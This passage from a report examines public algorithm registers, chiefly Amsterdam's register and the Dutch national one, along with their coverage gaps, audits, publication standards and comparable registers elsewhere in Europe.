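Most of this work falls to people who did not build the register and may get little out of it. A parking department, for example, has to recognise that its software counts as an algorithm, find the documents, and update the entry whenever something changes. Some of the organisations van Vliet studied saw the register as only the last step in this process, while others used it to govern their algorithms. An organisation that only thinks about the register at the end may have to reconstruct decisions that nobody wrote down.

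Amsterdam seems to struggle to keep its register up to date. In April 2026, 58 of the 61 entries had last been edited between 9 and 17 September 2025. The city apparently updates entries in large batches and then leaves most of them alone, so a status of "in use" may be many months old.

### Ten municipalities compared

Bagchi's study for Bits of Freedom gives some idea of how Amsterdam compares with other Dutch cities. It covered the ten largest municipalities and examined their compliance with the GDPR, the European data protection law. Bagchi counted their entries in the national register in 2025:

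| Municipality | Total | In use | Out of use | In development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 46 | 9 | 11 |
| Utrecht | 41 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| The Hague | 37 | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Groningen | 15 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Tilburg | 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Almere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Amsterdam accounts for about a third of the 193 entries. The numbers mostly reflect how willing each city is to publish, although Bagchi also considers Amsterdam the Dutch leader in using algorithms. Rotterdam listed 18 systems, but its own audit office had identified at least 60 that were very advanced and possibly risky. Breda listed none, although journalists had found that it used dragnet methods to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods, knowing it had no legal basis to do so. The Open State Foundation's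 *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) had already called a complete national register by 2025 unattainable.

Amsterdam's total fell from 66 in Bagchi's count to 61 in April 2026, and the number of systems in development roughly halved. The city may have deleted projects it abandoned before use. If so, it repeated the mistake of 2021, because people can learn as much from an abandoned project as from a successful one.

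Bagchi also found that the register still lists a programme that once used ProKid+, a risk-profiling algorithm, to predict which young people were more likely to commit a crime. Amsterdam no longer does this, and the entry does not make clear what kind of algorithm the programme involves. The April 2026 list has an entry, probably the same one, for approaches "at the intersection of safety, care and the social domain". A parent whose child was in the programme would learn very little from it.

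To learn more than the register entries showed, Bits of Freedom filed disclosure requests with all ten municipalities under the Dutch open government act. It asked for impact assessments and bias analyses, focusing on fraud detection and risk profiling in social services and enforcement. Eight municipalities missed the legal deadline for a decision. Bagchi found that the assessments were sometimes missing or too limited, and that the municipalities regularly had no legal basis for using an algorithm. Most of the systems were used to find people breaking rules, often with fairly simple calculations derived from legislation.

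The requests also show a limit of Amsterdam's entries. A resident who reads "DPIA" in a field learns that a document exists, but the risks and the city's answers to them are in the document itself. Bagchi wants the law to make registration compulsory and to require municipalities to publish their assessments, and rejects the argument that publication would reveal sensitive information.

### Whether registers help watchdogs and overseers

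Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a researcher at Utrecht University, analysed five AI registers and interviewed 20 people who might be expected to use one: six responsible managers, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from civil society watchdog groups. She presented the results together, so readers can't tell which complaints concerned Amsterdam.

Some of her interviewees wanted quite basic information. One thought it would be useful just to know whether an organisation was running algorithms at all, to keep track of the risks. Another was more interested in how an organisation maintained a system, which regular checks it ran and how long it planned to keep using the system. Neither request requires source code. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet distinguish in their talk between revealing a system's inner workings and explaining its purpose, impact and accountability, and both requests are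 largely for explanation.

Interviewees complained that registers lacked a clear goal, a defined audience, regulation and oversight. One recalled that registers were originally meant to let citizens verify that there was no unlawful discrimination. The goal had since become "so watered down" that this person could no longer say what information a register needed to contain. Consistent with this, Amsterdam's first entries had a heading on non-discrimination in 2020 but lost it in the national format. Others described registers as a checklist or a token gesture, because organisations wanted one but did not provide the means to maintain it. Nieuwenhuizen calls the result *schijntransparantie*, or deceptive transparency.

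But interviewees also mentioned benefits inside the organisations, such as greater awareness, better decisions and earlier identification of risks. One expected registers to have a "disciplining effect" on civil servants and saw only advantages in this. These views give Floridi's argument some support from people closer to the work than he was, but they are still opinions. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare how departments built and checked their systems before and after learning they would have to publish them.

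## From city register to national register, and registers elsewhere, 2020 to 2026

The national register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal, in which false fraud accusations brought down the Dutch government in 2021. According to Computable, a Dutch IT news site, officials had trusted computer models for years, and some of the algorithms were prone to ethnic profiling. A parliamentary committee called its report on the affair *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). The government later reminded the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, that the affair involved more than data, since families had got into financial trouble and some had broken up.

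Parliament debated the report in January 2021. On the 19th, Jesse Klaver, leader of the green party GroenLinks, tabled a motion with seven other members. In *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) asked the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in its risk models. They didn't think removing nationality would be enough, because a postcode or even an IP address can also produce a discriminatory profile. So they also asked for a register of the government's algorithms, with the purpose and datasets of each, to let everyone check for discrimination.

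In October, Dassen (2021), in *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, asked the government to make the register compulsory. The first version went online on 21 December 2022, without a legal duty to use it. The letter announcing it to parliament, Ministerie van BZK's *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (2022), refers to both requests. (BZK is the Dutch interior ministry.)

Amsterdam's role is harder to establish. The motion does not mention the city, although Klaver's term for the register he wanted, *algoritmeregister*, was also the name of the website Amsterdam had opened less than four months earlier. In Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, calls the city's experience an important inspiration. According to the article, the ministry involved Amsterdam from the start. This is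 plausible, but the article is a government website's tribute to the city, published five years after the motion. It misdates the city register to 2019 and gives no example of anything the ministry copied.

The scandal explains the Dutch national register better than Amsterdam's example does. Parliament would have had good reason to ask for a register even if Amsterdam had never built its own. Amsterdam probably made the national register easier to build, because the ministry could consult people who had already built one.

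### From five headings to a national standard

An entry in the national register follows a publication standard, which the ministry maintains. Ministerie van BZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) is version 1.0.10. Most of Amsterdam's original headings have a counterpart:

| City register, 2020 | National register |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Data |
| Data processing | Technical design |
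| Human oversight | Human intervention |
| Risks | Risk management |
| Non-discrimination | No separate field |
| No separate heading | Considerations, impact assessment, legal basis, external provider, status, publication category |

"Considerations" covers the advantages and disadvantages of using the system. The publication category sorts entries into high-risk AI systems (as defined in the EU's AI Act), "impactful" algorithms, and all others. Impactful algorithms are broadly those that bring the government into direct contact with residents, for example by helping to decide on a benefit or a parking fine.

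The new fields are mostly improvements, since readers can now see who supplied a system and whether the authority still uses it. But dropping the non-discrimination heading is strange, because parliament had asked for the register so that people could check for discrimination. An authority can still discuss discrimination under risks, and an IAMA should cover it, but in 2020 an authority with nothing to say about it would have had to leave a visible gap under that heading.

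*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) points out that the standard's data field does not separate the data used to build a model from the data it processes every day. The standard also does not require authorities to register a system before they start using it.

For a while, Amsterdam published in both its own register and the national one. By mid-February 2024 it had 40 entries in the national register, more than any other municipality, according to Gemeente.nu (2024). The city register merged into the national one on 1 January 2025, which saved Amsterdam management costs.

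### How much the national register covers

The national register opened with 109 entries from 14 organisations. It had 610 entries in December 2024 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, 69 of them from Amsterdam, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). A few weeks later, Das and Guha (2026) used 1,507 Dutch records in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. The ministry wants to reach 1,600 entries in 2026, which looks feasible because authorities added 20 to 35 a month that spring.

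The dashboard shows 513 affiliated organisations, but many have published nothing, so Digital Government overstates the number of contributors when it credits these entries to "more than 500 participating government organisations". More than a third of the 342 municipalities had no entries in June 2026. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any, and Amstelveen, which borders Amsterdam, had not joined.

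Coverage has improved. In December 2024 only 114 municipalities had published anything, and by June 2026 well over half of all municipalities had. All ten cities that Bits of Freedom (2025) compared now have entries. Nijmegen and Breda, which had none in that study, now have four and two. Almere went from one to 15, and Rotterdam from 18 to 28.

Nobody knows how many entries there ought to be. The best-known estimate comes from the Open State Foundation, which calculated in December 2024 that the register contained less than 2% of impactful government algorithms. The calculation is simple:

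286 impactful entries / (1,600 organisations × 10 algorithms each) = 1.8%

The 2% is the share of an estimated 16,000 impactful algorithms that appeared in the register. It counts only entries categorised as impactful, but including the 25 high-risk AI systems listed at the time would barely change it. The average of ten comes from the developers of the IAMA, who estimated around 20 for larger municipalities and around five for smaller ones. Amsterdam had categorised 32 entries as impactful by April 2026, so the estimate can be inaccurate for an individual city. Even if the true total were only a tenth of the estimate, the register would have contained 18% of it.

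The ministry commissioned ICTU, a foundation that runs government IT projects, to study the people who consulted the register. For *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), researchers interviewed 50 of them in May and June 2023. Just over half thought the site worked well. The interviewees most often asked for fewer empty or badly completed fields. Some knew that an authority had carried out a DPIA that its entry didn't mention, and this made them doubt the rest. They suggested that authorities give a reason for each blank, such as "not relevant" or "we are working on this".

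Finding an entry could also be difficult. A search for *parkeren*, the Dutch verb for "to park", returned nothing, while *parkeer* returned results. Some interviewees wanted to search by postcode, which would help a resident who has seen a camera in the street but doesn't know the system's name. But only four of the 43 interviews were with ordinary citizens. Most of the others were with professionals such as regulators, researchers and civil servants, so the study provides little evidence about whether the public could use the register.

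### Promises without a legal duty

Parliament kept pushing for a fuller register. In the 2022–2023 session, a large majority backed a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz to require central government to register every new high-risk algorithm and carry out an IAMA for it, Computable reported. The motion did not create a legal duty, and Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation, told parliament in mid-2023 that one could not come quickly because legislation took too long. Andries Kok of the association of Dutch municipalities didn't want a legal duty yet. He told Gemeente.nu that lawmakers should first decide what it was for and whether municipalities could comply, though he thought it inevitable for high-risk systems.

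In December 2023 all the ministries promised to have the register completely up to date in 2025. A year later they had 22 entries between them, and five of the 15 ministries had none. Early in 2025, in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the member Six Dijkstra reminded the government of its ambition to fill the register by the end of the year and said the register's content was still "very limited".

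By September 2025 the government had narrowed its promise. State secretary Eddie van Marum wrote in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that ministries would register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. Some ministries had sent parliament a schedule for registering other impactful algorithms. The justice and asylum ministries, for instance, told the Tweede Kamer about a project group that helped their agencies write entries in plain Dutch and organised two rounds of publication a year.

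Van Marum also decided against a legal duty for the time being. He preferred to develop the Algoritmekader, the government's guidance on using algorithms responsibly, into rules that auditors could check. Elected councils and regulators could then use the audits to hold organisations to account.

This plan depends on organisations using the guidance, and a year later few appeared to be doing so. The central government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, examined eight national bodies and found that six had barely known the Algoritmekader existed, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). Staff who built or managed algorithms found it too complicated. Only three of the eight could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR.

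In a second investigation, published with the first in October 2026, the auditors read 37 register entries from ten national bodies. The administrative fields nearly always followed the publication standard, but most of the substantive ones did not. The bodies listed almost only advantages under "considerations". The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and an outsider could not understand a third of the entries.

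Das and Guha found that authorities had filled in about 84% of the available fields in most of the Dutch records. That percentage seems to overstate how informative the records are, because a field counts as completed even if it lists only advantages and omits every drawback.

The audit also found a reason why systems never reach the register: five of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought. Two of the five called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register a system. Amsterdam's purchasing conditions were meant to give a city the information for an entry, but someone still has to write it. All ten bodies belonged to central government, so these figures do not measure Amsterdam's entries. But municipalities also buy much of their software and may well have the same problem.

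The register still has gaps, even in the policy area that led to its creation. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper de Volkskrant about an unregistered algorithm at Dienst Toeslagen, the government's benefits agency. Since 2022 the agency has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024. But the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that colleagues who investigate misuse could read the advisers' notes. Parents might want to know this before accepting help, and a register entry would have been an obvious place to tell them.

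### The European database

European law goes further than Dutch policy but covers fewer systems. Article 71 of the AI Act creates an EU database of high-risk AI systems, which will be public except for a section on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Under the Act's original timetable, the registration duty would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. In 2026 Peljto and colleagues still described the database as unavailable.

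The EU database set up under the AI Act will not replace the Dutch register. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give logistic regression as an example of something that is not AI. On that reading, the Act would not cover SIA, the system Amsterdam uses to sort residents' reports, because it relies on logistic regression. The exclusion matters little for complaints about rubbish, but it matters more for a simple scoring rule that decides who gets a benefit, which can do a lot of harm without counting as AI. Amsterdam's 2020 definition would have covered both systems.

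### One description in many towns

The text of the national register contains the clearest case of borrowing from Amsterdam. Amsterdam released SIA's software as open source under the name Signalen, and other municipalities adopted both the software and Amsterdam's description of it.

Aa en Hunze, a municipality in the rural province of Drenthe, has an entry called *Signals* in the Algorithm Register. According to the entry, residents used to have difficulty choosing a category because "the municipality is a complex organisation and the list of categories is long". Enschede's entry and Almere's, *Public space reports*, contain exactly the same words. All three entries repeat Amsterdam's 40% threshold for human review and its account of the method almost word for word.

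Copying an entry is sensible when the software is the same and saves a small municipality a lot of work, but details of one city's system can end up in another's entry. According to Almere's entry, doubtful reports are checked by staff at the "Action Service Centre", which is Amsterdam's name for its own service desk. The entry also gives the number of earlier reports used to train the model as 300,000, the same as in Amsterdam. Almere may have adopted Amsterdam's trained model, but its entry reads as if the city had used its own reports. Aa en Hunze was more careful. It changed the name of the desk, left out the number and credited Amsterdam as the developer.

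The municipalities also disagree about whether the system is an impactful algorithm. Aa en Hunze classes it as one, but Enschede, Almere and Amsterdam do not. Either view is defensible, since the software handles messages from residents but its mistakes do little harm. This disagreement makes totals such as Open State's 286 less reliable, because they partly depend on how each municipality interprets the category.

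### Other cities and countries

Outside the Netherlands, Amsterdam's best-documented influence is on the Algorithmic Transparency Standard of Eurocities, a network of European cities. Nine cities helped develop it, including Barcelona, Rotterdam, Brussels and Sofia. Wray (2023), in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, reported that the standard built on the work of Amsterdam and Helsinki. It is also the clearest evidence of Helsinki's influence after 2020.

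The Eurocities standard covers more than the Dutch one in some respects. Peljto and colleagues describe a required field for training data, another for ways to object, and an optional field for bias in the data and how the city compensates for it. This optional field addresses the same concern as Amsterdam's old non-discrimination heading. Cities don't have to use the standard, and even its required fields accept any text.

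Scotland's national AI register runs on Saidot's platform, which Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities to use. Scotland did not define its own set of fields. This is good evidence that a register's design can spread with a supplier's software, much as Amsterdam's wording spread with Signalen.

Similar ideas may have developed independently elsewhere. According to Das and Guha, registers appeared in Nantes, Antibes and Lyon after those in Amsterdam and Helsinki, but the French law of 2016 and Etalab's working group on inventories both predate the Amsterdam launch. The French cities may have looked at Amsterdam's website, but they already had a reason to make inventories. The British government launched a recording standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. The government could have learned from Amsterdam, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

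Das and Guha examined more systematically whether registers were becoming alike. They collected 8,368 records from national and international inventories covering 72 countries, and checked which of 23 kinds of information each inventory had fields for. Nearly all included basic information such as a description of the system. Only the Dutch and American inventories had fields for risks, and only the American one had a field for how people could appeal. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies had completed only 55% of them.

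The researchers measured the similarity of two inventories by dividing the number of fields they shared by the number in at least one. If two inventories have ten fields each and share eight, they have 12 different fields between them, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The average over all pairs was 0.53. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and pairs launched further apart averaged 0.504. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the study found no significant convergence.

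This result can't show how much influence Amsterdam had. Das and Guha excluded registers run by individual cities, so they didn't compare the 2020 design with other registers, although Amsterdam's current entries are part of the Dutch data. Their test checks for similarity between inventories launched at about the same time, so it would also miss slow borrowing, such as a country copying Amsterdam's 2020 fields in 2025.

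The researchers also compared the Dutch national register with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European inventory that lists 168 Dutch uses of AI. They could match only nine of these to the register. Some of the others may be missing from the register, but the two lists define systems differently, and the researchers accepted only matches they could verify.

Germany has no federal register. Peljto and colleagues audited its two main public platforms in 2026, using a checklist based on a recent proposal for a national one. Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten is a marketplace where public bodies can find AI systems to reuse. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in operation and had 115 by May 2026. Plattform Lernende Systeme mainly showcases research and industry, and publishes nothing about the risks of the systems it lists. Both platforms gave little information about training data and offered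 the public few ways to respond. The marketplace has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers examined.
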